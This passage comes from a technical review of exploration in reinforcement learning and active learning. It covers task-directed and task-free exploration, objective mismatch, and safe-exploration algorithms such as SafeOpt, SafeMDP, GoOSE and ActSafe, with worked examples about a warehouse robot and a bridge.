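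These are the clearest experimental evidence for task-directed exploration, but they come from small problems. The states consist of two to ten numbers, the reward function is known, and a Gaussian process can model the dynamics well. A neural-network planner that didn't seek information needed thousands of samples for the pendulum, but it solved the harder plasma task with 400, only twice as many as TIP. TIP also needs a lot of computation, because it plans in each sampled version of the dynamics.

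A wrong belief can mislead this method. For example, if every dynamics model the agent samples wrongly predicts that driving fast will give poor results, the agent may never try it.

### When a more accurate model controls worse

Mehta and colleagues also measured the models' accuracy. In the 2021 experiments, they compared one run of BARL with one run of the agent that learned the dynamics everywhere. BARL's model made much better predictions at the states the planner used but much worse ones at randomly chosen states, and only BARL solved the arm task. TIP similarly had the lowest errors at states that mattered for control, but not at random states.

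Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem "objective mismatch" in 2020. Researchers train a model to predict well on average but use it to choose actions, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Suppose one model has an error of 1 in every state, while another has an error of 0.1 in the 10% of states that the robot will use and 5 in the rest. The second model is better for this robot, even though its average error is about 4.5.

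*Improving Model-Based Control and Active Exploration with Reconstruction Uncertainty Optimization* (Di Palo and Valpola, 2018) seems to support exploration without a task. It measures uncertainty by the error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, because the error is low for familiar sequences of states and actions and high for unfamiliar ones. After 10,000 random steps in a simulated environment, the agent took 15,000 more, either at random or by planning actions that lead to high uncertainty.

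| Simulated environment | Prediction error, random exploration | Prediction error, seeking uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial process | 44.8 | 26.2 |
| Drone | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Four-legged robot | 7.5 | 6.4 |

Seeking uncertainty led to a more accurate model in all three environments, although the difference for the four-legged robot is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 2.4 with random exploration). Di Palo and Valpola write that the better models also lead to better control, but they did not measure this. The improvement in control that they did measure came from having the agent avoid sequences of actions with uncertain outcomes when it planned for a task, which made its plans work out more as predicted. This supports taking uncertainty into account while performing a task, but does not show whether the exploration improved control.

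### Exploring before anyone sets a task

Plan2Explore provides better evidence for broad exploration. Sekar and colleagues tested it on 20 control tasks with simulated bodies, where the agent saw only small camera images and explored without reward. The researchers then gave it a reward function, such as one for walking or flipping, and it trained a policy inside its world model without further practice in the environment. It did better than earlier agents that explored without rewards, and came close to an agent that had received the task's reward throughout. In another test, it explored for 1,000 episodes and then needed a few episodes of a task to become competitive with that agent.

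The conditions here differ from those in the TIP experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Standing, walking, running and flipping all depend on how the same few joints move, so much of what the agent learns is useful for several tasks. These environments also contain little irrelevant material, such as a storeroom full of boxes, that the agent could waste samples exploring. The agent can also reuse its data across tasks. Even if it needs twice as many samples as an agent that explores for a single task, it needs fewer in total than exploring separately for each task once there are three tasks.

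An agent can also prepare for many tasks without trying to learn all the dynamics. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that learns how often each policy will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose that, after this discounting, a policy will visit a shelf 0.5 times and a charger twice. If the reward is 10 for each visit to the shelf and 1 for each visit to the charger, the policy's value is 7. If the reward later changes to 3 for the charger and nothing for the shelf, the same counts give a value of 6.

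The agent trains an ensemble to make these predictions for a wide range of possible rewards. While exploring, it looks for the reward for which the ensemble's estimates of future value differ most, and follows the policy that seems best for that reward. It therefore seeks uncertainty about values without being tied to a particular task.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks with four simulated bodies and a maze, with ten runs for each method compared. It learned with less data than the original version, which picks imagined rewards at random. The advantage was small for the simulated cheetah, where random picks already worked fairly well. Random actions did much worse than either version.

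The experiments don't show whether this is better than seeking disagreement about the dynamics. The closest comparison is with Burda and colleagues' bonus, but the agent using it trained on data that other researchers had already collected, so its learning speed isn't comparable. Armengol Urpí and colleagues also tried seeking uncertainty about the visit predictions instead of the values. The two kinds of uncertainty were only weakly related in the maze, yet both versions performed about equally well. At least in these environments, which uncertainty the agent seeks seems to matter less than it did for the plasma controller.

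### What the simulators leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, where a failed run does little harm. Burda and colleagues found that their agent explored more when a "game over" didn't cut off its future novelty bonus. They argue that this suits simulated environments, because the main consequence of losing is having to replay the familiar part of the game. In one recorded episode, the bonus often rose sharply when the character lost a life, and such an agent is rewarded for failing in new ways.

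The same is true of exploring for information about the best path. TIP's score includes no reward while the agent explores, so it doesn't penalize driving into the lava. A real robot that did this might be damaged, and it would learn nothing more on that run.

Simulations also restart without human help. In the experiment with the real arm, a person put the objects back after every 100 actions or when none were left in front of the arm. Resetting by hand is practical for 700 actions, but not for the billions of frames that some of the Atari agents needed.

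A simulator can also be inaccurate. An agent that explores a simulated floor with the wrong friction becomes certain about that friction. All the models in its ensemble learn from the same simulated data, so they agree with one another and give no sign of the error. Mehta and colleagues expect simulators of complex systems to differ from the real systems, which is one reason they want to collect data from real machines. They name plasma control on a real fusion device as future work.

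Di Palo and Valpola suggest that an exploring agent could discard any plan whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This rule would keep the agent away from very unfamiliar situations, including harmless ones. But it wouldn't stop the delivery robot from driving fast on a wet floor once the robot had learned precisely how often it falls there.

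## Uncertainty about harmful outcomes and how to explore safely

A low average error can hide rare failures, as in the earlier example of images that show something dangerous. If one input in 10,000 leads to a failure and a model is wrong only on those inputs, it is 99.99% accurate. Random testing finds such failures slowly. The chance that $n$ random trials include no failure is $0.9999^n$, so it takes about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

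Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty means that the probabilities themselves are partly or wholly unknown. They argue that a low average loss, the usual aim of training, is not always enough for safety. The training data may contain no examples from rare regions, so the model's predictions there depend entirely on its built-in assumptions. The loss also usually measures the distance between a prediction and the truth, not injuries or deaths.

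Averages also describe the long run, while a system in use handles only a limited number of cases. If each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that costs 10,000, the average cost is 1 per trip. A robot that makes 100 trips has about a 99% chance of having no accident and therefore no cost. If it does have an accident, its cost averages at least 100 per trip.

An agent that acts may also have to cause a failure in order to observe it.

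### When crossing is the only test

The traveller from the earlier example can take a road worth 5 or a bridge worth 10 if it holds and −100 if it collapses, with a 5% chance of collapse. This time there is no inspector, so the traveller can test the bridge only by crossing it. If it holds, the traveller knows that it is sound and can use it on $n$ later trips. If it collapses, there are no later trips. The expected totals are

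$$\text{crossing: } 0.95\,(10+10n)-0.05\times100=4.5+9.5n,\qquad \text{road: } 5+5n.$$

With no later trips, the road is better by 0.5. With one later trip, crossing has an expected value of 14 and the road has 10, and each further trip adds 4.5 to the difference. A traveller who maximises expected value therefore crosses if there is at least one later trip on which to use the result.

A risk-averse traveller also dislikes the spread of possible outcomes, which we can express by subtracting the standard deviation from the expected value. With one later trip, the possible totals are 20 and −100, with a standard deviation of 26, so crossing scores −12 against the road's 10. As the number of later trips increases, the expected gain from crossing grows faster than the spread, and with 11 later trips crossing scores 61 against the road's 60.

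If a hard constraint instead forbids the traveller from accepting more than a 1% chance of collapse, the traveller cannot use the bridge, no matter how many trips remain.

| Rule | When the traveller crosses |
| --- | --- |
| Highest expected value | With 1 or more later trips |
| Highest expected value minus one standard deviation | With 11 or more |
| Highest expected value, if a collapse costs 10,000 | With 111 or more |
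| At most a 1% chance of collapse | Never |

As the third row shows, a larger penalty for collapse only raises the number of trips that justify the risk. The constraint, however, leaves the traveller 44.5 worse off on average when there are ten later trips. A traveller who never crosses also learns nothing about the bridge, and years later will still believe it has a 5% chance of collapse.

### Growing a safe set

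The traveller either crosses or doesn't, but many machines have settings in between, and a result at one setting provides information about similar ones. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, use this in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the setting $x$ with the highest value $f(x)$ while avoiding any setting whose value is below a safety threshold $h$. The user has to supply at least one safe setting to start from and a number $L$, the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance between settings. SafeOpt then repeats five steps:

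1. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and computes a confidence interval for each setting, $\mu(x)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$. It keeps only the part that lies inside all earlier intervals. The ends of what remains are the lower bound $l(x)$ and the upper bound $u(x)$.
2. It adds a setting $x'$ to the safe set if some safe setting $x$ satisfies $l(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them.
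3. It finds the expanders, which are safe settings where a good result could enlarge the safe set. For these, $u(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$ for at least one $x'$ outside the set.
4. It finds the safe settings that could still be the best, because their upper bounds are at least as high as the highest lower bound.
5. It tries the setting with the widest interval among those from steps 3 and 4.

Suppose the warehouse robot measures its grip on the floor as a score that must not fall below 0. The score changes by at most 20 for each metre per second change in speed, and the robot considers speeds in steps of 0.1 metres per second. The table shows possible results of tests at four speeds.

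| Speed tested (m/s) | Interval for the grip score | Speeds it certifies | Speeds it might certify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 6 to 10 | Up to 1.3 | Up to 1.5 |
| 1.3 | 3 to 5 | Up to 1.4 | Up to 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 2 to 3 | Up to 1.5 | Up to 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Up to 1.5 | Up to 1.5 |

At 1.0 metres per second the score is at least 6, so it can't reach 0 until the speed reaches 1.3. If the score at 1.0 turned out to be 10, speeds up to 1.5 would be safe, which makes 1.0 an expander. At 1.5, even the upper bound on the score is too low to certify 1.6 as safe, so the expansion ends.

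Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting SafeOpt tries during the run is safe. After a finite number of trials, it also finds a setting whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best it could have certified as safe. That setting may be worse than the best safe one, because SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe region to reach safe settings on the other side.

The proof needs wide confidence intervals. On trial $t$, they extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the mean, with $\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ limits how rough $f$ can be and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ results could provide about $f$. If $B$ and $\gamma_t$ both equal 1 and $\delta$ is 5%, the interval on the tenth trial extends 211 standard deviations either way. With intervals this wide, the safe set would hardly grow.

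The guarantee also depends on the assumptions about $f$. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) states that the algorithm respects the constraints provided that the confidence estimates hold. If the grip score could change by 40 per metre per second instead of 20, a score of 6 at 1.0 would guarantee safety only up to 1.15, and the robot might skid in its next test at 1.3.

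### What the expanders contribute

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions that met its assumptions, with 100 starting points for each. They compared it with GP-UCB, which ignores safety and always tries the setting with the highest upper bound on its value, and with Safe-UCB, which does the same within the safe set. GP-UCB tried a number of unsafe settings. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it never tried the low-value settings at the edge of its safe set, even if there were better settings beyond them. SafeOpt found better settings than Safe-UCB on average.

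The next experiments compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB on existing records of film ratings and of muscle responses in rats with spinal cord injuries. The rat data covered 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, some of which could be painful. SafeOpt rarely chose an unsafe film or configuration, while GP-UCB soon did. Because these experiments used recorded results, they show how well SafeOpt chooses but do not test it on a live animal.

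*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains why an algorithm needs both to expand the safe set and to search for the best setting inside it. An algorithm that only tries to expand the set keeps sampling near the border until very little uncertainty remains there, while one that only searches inside the set stops expanding it once the best setting no longer seems to be near the border. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) handles expansion in a first stage and optimisation in a second.

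*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* later criticised most methods for needing a grid of options and for making smoothness assumptions that give the user another critical number to set. Sui and colleagues had noted that in practice users can drop $L$ and certify settings from the confidence intervals alone. The basic design has lasted, however, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still builds on a safe set, expanders and possible maximisers.

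### Measurements and flights

Safety limits can also apply to active learning, because a query meant to improve the model can do damage. For example, an engineer modeling an engine has to choose operating points to measure on a test bench, and some of them could overheat the engine. Schreiter et al. (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, address this kind of problem by combining an entropy score with a classifier that separates safe from unsafe regions. They prove an upper bound on the probability of failure and test the method on the task of holding up an inverted pendulum.

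*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies a modified SafeOpt to four-rotor drones. The algorithm tests only controller parameters that are very likely to perform above a minimum level, judging this from the Gaussian process alone, without the Lipschitz constant $L$. The trials that enlarge the safe set also help to find the best parameters, because a high value at one setting rules out others that could not match it.

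*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes this family of methods as safe and remarkably data-efficient on real systems, but notes that they work only for controllers with few parameters. With ten values for each parameter, a controller with three parameters has 1,000 settings and one with ten parameters has 10 billion, while a neural-network policy can have millions of parameters.

### Being able to return

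SafeOpt can try any safe setting next, whatever it tried last, but a robot exploring unfamiliar ground has to travel from one place to the next and can get stuck on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to this situation with an algorithm called SafeMDP. SafeMDP adds a new state to the set that the agent may visit only if the state is safe with high confidence and the agent can both reach it from the existing set and return through safe states. The agent then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander.

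Turchetta and colleagues tested this in a simulation with elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover moved one metre at a time and could climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the limit at 25°, a rise of 47 centimetres per metre. The area contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. A slope limit alone would not keep the rover out, because it allowed driving downhill.

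SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement, without taking an unsafe action. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck quickly. A version without the slope limit eventually attempted an unsafe slope at the crater, as did random exploration. When Turchetta and colleagues removed only the preference for expanders, the rover stayed safe but explored little of the area.

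SafeMDP provably explores the whole safely reachable area to a chosen accuracy and, with high probability, never visits an unsafe state. But the proof assumes that movement isn't random and that the agent knows where each action leads, so the agent is uncertain only about which states or actions are safe. The warehouse robot's movement is random, because even a slow step ends in a fall 1% of the time.

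The Mars simulation also used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. With $\beta$ fixed at 2, the intervals extended 1.4 standard deviations either side of the mean, and Turchetta and colleagues aimed for safety at each round instead of over the whole run. If each of 525 steps had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 99.5%. To keep the risk for the whole run at 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.002%. The simulation shows that looser settings can work on one map, but the proof doesn't apply to that run.

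A safe place can also become dangerous later, for example when someone spills water on a dry floor. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) extends the method to safety that changes over time.

### Expanding only where the task needs it

SafeOpt and SafeMDP try to enlarge the safe set wherever they can. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls SafeOpt's expansion "undirected". Undirected expansion can waste trials, just as exploring without regard to a task can. For example, if slow doors mean that the warehouse robot gains nothing from driving faster than 1.2 metres per second, trials to find out whether 1.5 is safe are wasted.

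*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced an algorithm called GoOSE for this reason. Another algorithm, with no safety rule, suggests what to try, and GoOSE decides whether to allow it. GoOSE maintains a pessimistic safe set, based on the lower bounds, and an optimistic one, based on the upper bounds. After the robot's tests at 1.0 metres per second, the pessimistic set goes up to 1.3 and the optimistic set up to 1.5. The robot can try a suggested speed of 1.2, but if the suggestion is 1.4, GoOSE first tests speeds in the pessimistic set that could show whether 1.4 is safe. It doesn't let the other algorithm suggest 1.8, which is outside both sets.

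GoOSE also updates its safe set faster. In a chain of 100 states where each state's lower bound certifies the next, SafeMDP needs 99 rounds to certify them all and GoOSE needs one. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, GoOSE takes only safe actions, and in their experiments it needed significantly less data than earlier methods. Its worst-case guarantee is no better, because some tasks require the agent to learn the whole boundary.

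### Safe policies under unknown dynamics

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, extends safe sets to settings where the dynamics are unknown and may be random. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and sets a limit on the expected total cost per run. ActSafe evaluates each policy by its highest expected cost under any dynamics model consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level. A new policy joins the safe set if it is similar enough to one already in the set that its expected cost must also stay within the limit.

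While exploring, ActSafe follows the policy

$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal S_n}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big\|\Big],$$

where $\mathcal S_n$ is the set of safe policies, $\mathcal M_n$ is the set of plausible models and $\sigma_{n-1}$ is the epistemic uncertainty about the next state. It therefore assumes the worst about cost and the best about how much it will learn. After a fixed number of runs, it stops exploring and maximises reward within the safe set.

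A simplified version of the warehouse problem shows how the safe set grows. The robot may fall in at most one run in ten. It can also drive at a medium speed, and it knows only that between 0.5% and 4% of medium steps end in a fall. A run with one medium step and four slow ones has at most a 7.8% chance of a fall, so the robot may try it. A run with five medium steps could have an 18% chance, so the robot may not try it yet. Once the robot has narrowed the range to between 1% and 2%, five medium steps have at most a 9.6% chance of a fall, so it may try them.

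If the true rate is 1.5%, narrowing the range that far takes about 2,400 runs with one medium step each (for an interval of two standard errors either way). The limit applies to the average over runs, so the robot can obey it and still fall in some of them.

ActSafe provably keeps to the limit throughout learning with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of runs. When As and colleagues published it, they knew of no earlier method with both guarantees for agents that learn a model with continuous states and actions. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise and an initial set of safe policies, which As and colleagues suggest getting from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations.

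Another version uses neural networks and learns from camera images. On simulated benchmarks, it violated the constraints significantly less often than other methods. This result is weaker than the theorem because the true dynamics may fall outside the network's uncertainty estimate.

### One model for labelling and for control

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used the same kind of model for active learning and for control. It predicts

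$$y=f(x,z;\mathcal W)+\varepsilon.$$

The probability distribution over the network's weights $\mathcal W$ represents epistemic uncertainty and narrows as data accumulate. The random input $z$ takes a new value for each example and, together with the noise $\varepsilon$, represents aleatoric uncertainty. With $z$, the model can learn, for example, that a robot on a wet floor either stops at once or skids a long way, with nothing in between. In Osband and colleagues' epistemic neural networks, the random input represents epistemic uncertainty instead.

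For active learning, Depeweg and colleagues chose the inputs with the most epistemic uncertainty, measured by the BALD score. They compared this with choosing by total entropy, and with a Gaussian process that also used total entropy. They ran each method for 150 rounds, labeling a batch of inputs in each round, and repeated every experiment five times. The first of three problems had more noise at some inputs than at others. In the second, each outcome followed one of two curves at random. The third, "wet chicken", was a random two-dimensional system that sends the agent back to the start whenever it crosses one edge. The table gives the log-likelihood of test data, where higher is better.

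| Problem | Epistemic part only | Total entropy | Gaussian process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven noise | −1.79 | −1.92 | −2.09 |
| Two possible curves | −2.04 | −2.06 | −2.86 |
| Wet chicken | 1.18 | 0.57 | −3.22 |

Choosing by the epistemic part clearly helped in the first and third problems. In the second, both scores were high in the same places, so the choice of score made little difference. In the wet-chicken problem, epistemic uncertainty was highest near the edge that sends the agent back, even though the agent had less data elsewhere. The sudden jump makes the dynamics there harder to learn, and counting visits alone would not have revealed this.

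For control, the agent had a fixed set of data from a running system and could not collect more. Depeweg and colleagues split the variance of the cost $c_t$ at each step into two parts:

$$\sigma^2(c_t)=\underbrace{\sigma^2_{\mathcal W}\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid\mathcal W]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal W}\big[\sigma^2(c_t\mid\mathcal W)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The agent then minimised its expected total cost plus a penalty for risk,

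$$\sum_t\sqrt{\beta^2\times\text{epistemic part}+\gamma^2\times\text{aleatoric part}},$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each kind of risk. Suppose half of the plausible models predict an average cost of 4 and the other half 8, and each expects a standard deviation of 3 around its own average. The expected cost is 6, the epistemic variance is 4 and the aleatoric variance is 9. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0, the penalty is 2. If $\beta$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 1, it is 3.

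Depeweg and colleagues tested this in two simulators, one of an industrial process and one of a wind turbine. In the industrial process, a policy that ignored both risks had a high cost, and after 20 steps its actual costs diverged from the model's predictions. With $\beta$ at 4 and $\gamma$ at 0, the actual costs were lower and close to the predictions. Larger values of $\beta$ brought the predicted and actual costs closer still but raised the average cost.

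In the industrial process, penalising aleatoric risk made performance worse, and a simpler penalty for moving away from the training data gave a worse trade-off than the epistemic penalty. In the wind turbine, the best results came with $\gamma$ at 7.5, because turbulence strongly affects cost in the noisiest conditions.

These results support treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately, at least in simulation. But Depeweg and colleagues could compare many values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the true simulator, while the operator of a real turbine would have to choose them with much less evidence. The split between the two kinds of uncertainty also depended on how they approximated the distribution of the weights. One setting of the approximation agreed well with a slower, more reliable method, but others did not.

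### Why the same term can be a bonus or a penalty

Suppose the agent in the last example also has an option that always costs 7. The uncertain option has an expected cost of 6 and an epistemic standard deviation of 2. An optimistic agent subtracts the standard deviation from the expected cost, gets 4, and takes the uncertain option. A cautious agent adds it, gets 8, and takes the certain option. For rewards the signs are reversed, so GP-UCB uses $\mu+\sqrt\beta\,\sigma$ to decide what to try, while a safety check uses $\mu-\sqrt\beta\,\sigma$.

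The bonus is a rough substitute for the value of what the agent will learn. It makes sense if the agent can use the result later and can recover from a bad one. A doctor with many patients may have good reason to try an unfamiliar drug if its worst effect is a mild rash. Depeweg and colleagues' agent could not learn from its actions, so it had nothing to gain from choosing uncertain ones and risked relying on a wrong prediction.

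Planning makes such losses more likely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that planners can favour actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. If 100 plans all have a true value of 0, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 2.5. An exploring agent finds the error by trying the plan, but an agent that has only one chance is left with the loss.

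Aleatoric uncertainty doesn't justify a learning bonus, but it may still justify a penalty, as it did for the wind turbine. SafeOpt and ActSafe treat epistemic uncertainty as a reason both for and against choosing an option. They look for uncertain options but allow only those that are safe under pessimistic assumptions.

### When caution prevents learning

One objection to safety limits is that they can prevent an agent from gathering the evidence that would justify acting. A 1% limit may be sensible given what the traveller knows, but if the bridge is sound, a traveller who keeps to the limit loses 5 on every trip and never finds out.

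Expanding a safe set step by step avoids this when small steps are possible. For example, the traveller could first send light loads across the bridge, if the way it bends under them shows how it will respond to heavier ones. But Sui and colleagues point out that an algorithm can never certify settings outside the set it can reach from its starting point, so some safe options will remain forbidden.

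Another answer is to use sensors before acting. If the inspector who is right 90% of the time passes the bridge, the chance of collapse falls from 5% to 0.6%, which is within the 1% limit. A hard limit can make such safe information much more valuable. With ten later trips, the inspection raises the expected total of a traveller bound by the limit by 46.25, from 55 to 101.25, but adds only 1.75 for a traveller who would have crossed anyway.

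Simulation, which As and colleagues suggest, can provide the first safe policies. But if the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, those policies may be unsafe from the start, and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

An agent can also ask a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe the reject option, in which a model declines to make a prediction and a person usually examines the case instead. Models often decline when an input lies close to the boundary between two classes. That works where training data are plentiful, but where there are none, the position of the boundary is a guess. They therefore suggest always sending rare combinations of features to a person. Human review is too slow for decisions that a machine must make in milliseconds, so for those they suggest an automatic stop.

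All of these answers need something the bridge example lacked, such as smaller steps, a reliable sensor, an accurate simulator or a person who knows more than the agent. Without any of them, people have to choose between accepting the risk and giving up what the agent might have learned.

### Compound uncertainty and safe world models

In *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, Banerjee and Goan (2026) study agents that are uncertain about both their state and the dynamics. For example, a robot that drifts off course may have misjudged its position, or it may have a loose wheel. It needs to know its position to tell which wheel is loose, but it needs to know how its wheels behave to work out its position.

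Researchers tested a simulated two-legged robot in 120 configurations that combined hidden sensor readings with changes to its dynamics, such as a heavier body or delayed movements. In one severe case, hiding sensors reduced performance by 19% and changing the dynamics reduced it by 27%, but the two together reduced it by 77%, well above the sum of 46%. In most configurations, though, the two problems didn't make each other much worse. The combined loss exceeded the sum by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of configurations (23% of those with delayed movements and 9% of those without).

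Banerjee and Goan propose using the mutual information between the state and the dynamics to measure how strongly the two uncertainties are linked. When the mutual information is high, the robot would tighten its safety limit and make small diagnostic movements to find the fault. The main experiments measure how the robot fails without this system, but don't test whether the system would prevent those failures. They also acknowledge that the ensemble in their design can't yet learn from the diagnostic movements.

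The measure is less convincing than the idea behind it. Mutual information is hard to calculate, so the measure instead adds a score for prediction errors to a score for hidden sensors and delays. Two independent uncertainties could both be large and give a high total, even though their mutual information would be zero. A one-step delay also adds 0.3 by definition. The average total was 0.332 with delay alone and 0.036 under normal conditions, so a one-step delay would account for almost all of the difference.

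Wang and colleagues survey 163 works on the safety of world models. They argue that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors can also enter through sensors, memory, planning or delays in carrying out an action. In their hypothetical example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, plans a path through it and then has too little time to stop. Their main contribution is a six-stage framework, from observation to feedback, for tracing such errors. The framework is not evidence that any defence works.

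The survey also points out that information sufficient for a task may not be sufficient for safety. Suppose the delivery robot takes equally long to cross either of two corridors, but people often step out of a doorway in one of them. A model trained only to predict delivery times could treat the corridors as identical. An agent that explored only to improve those predictions would have no reason to learn about the doorway, so its designer would have to have it predict collisions too.
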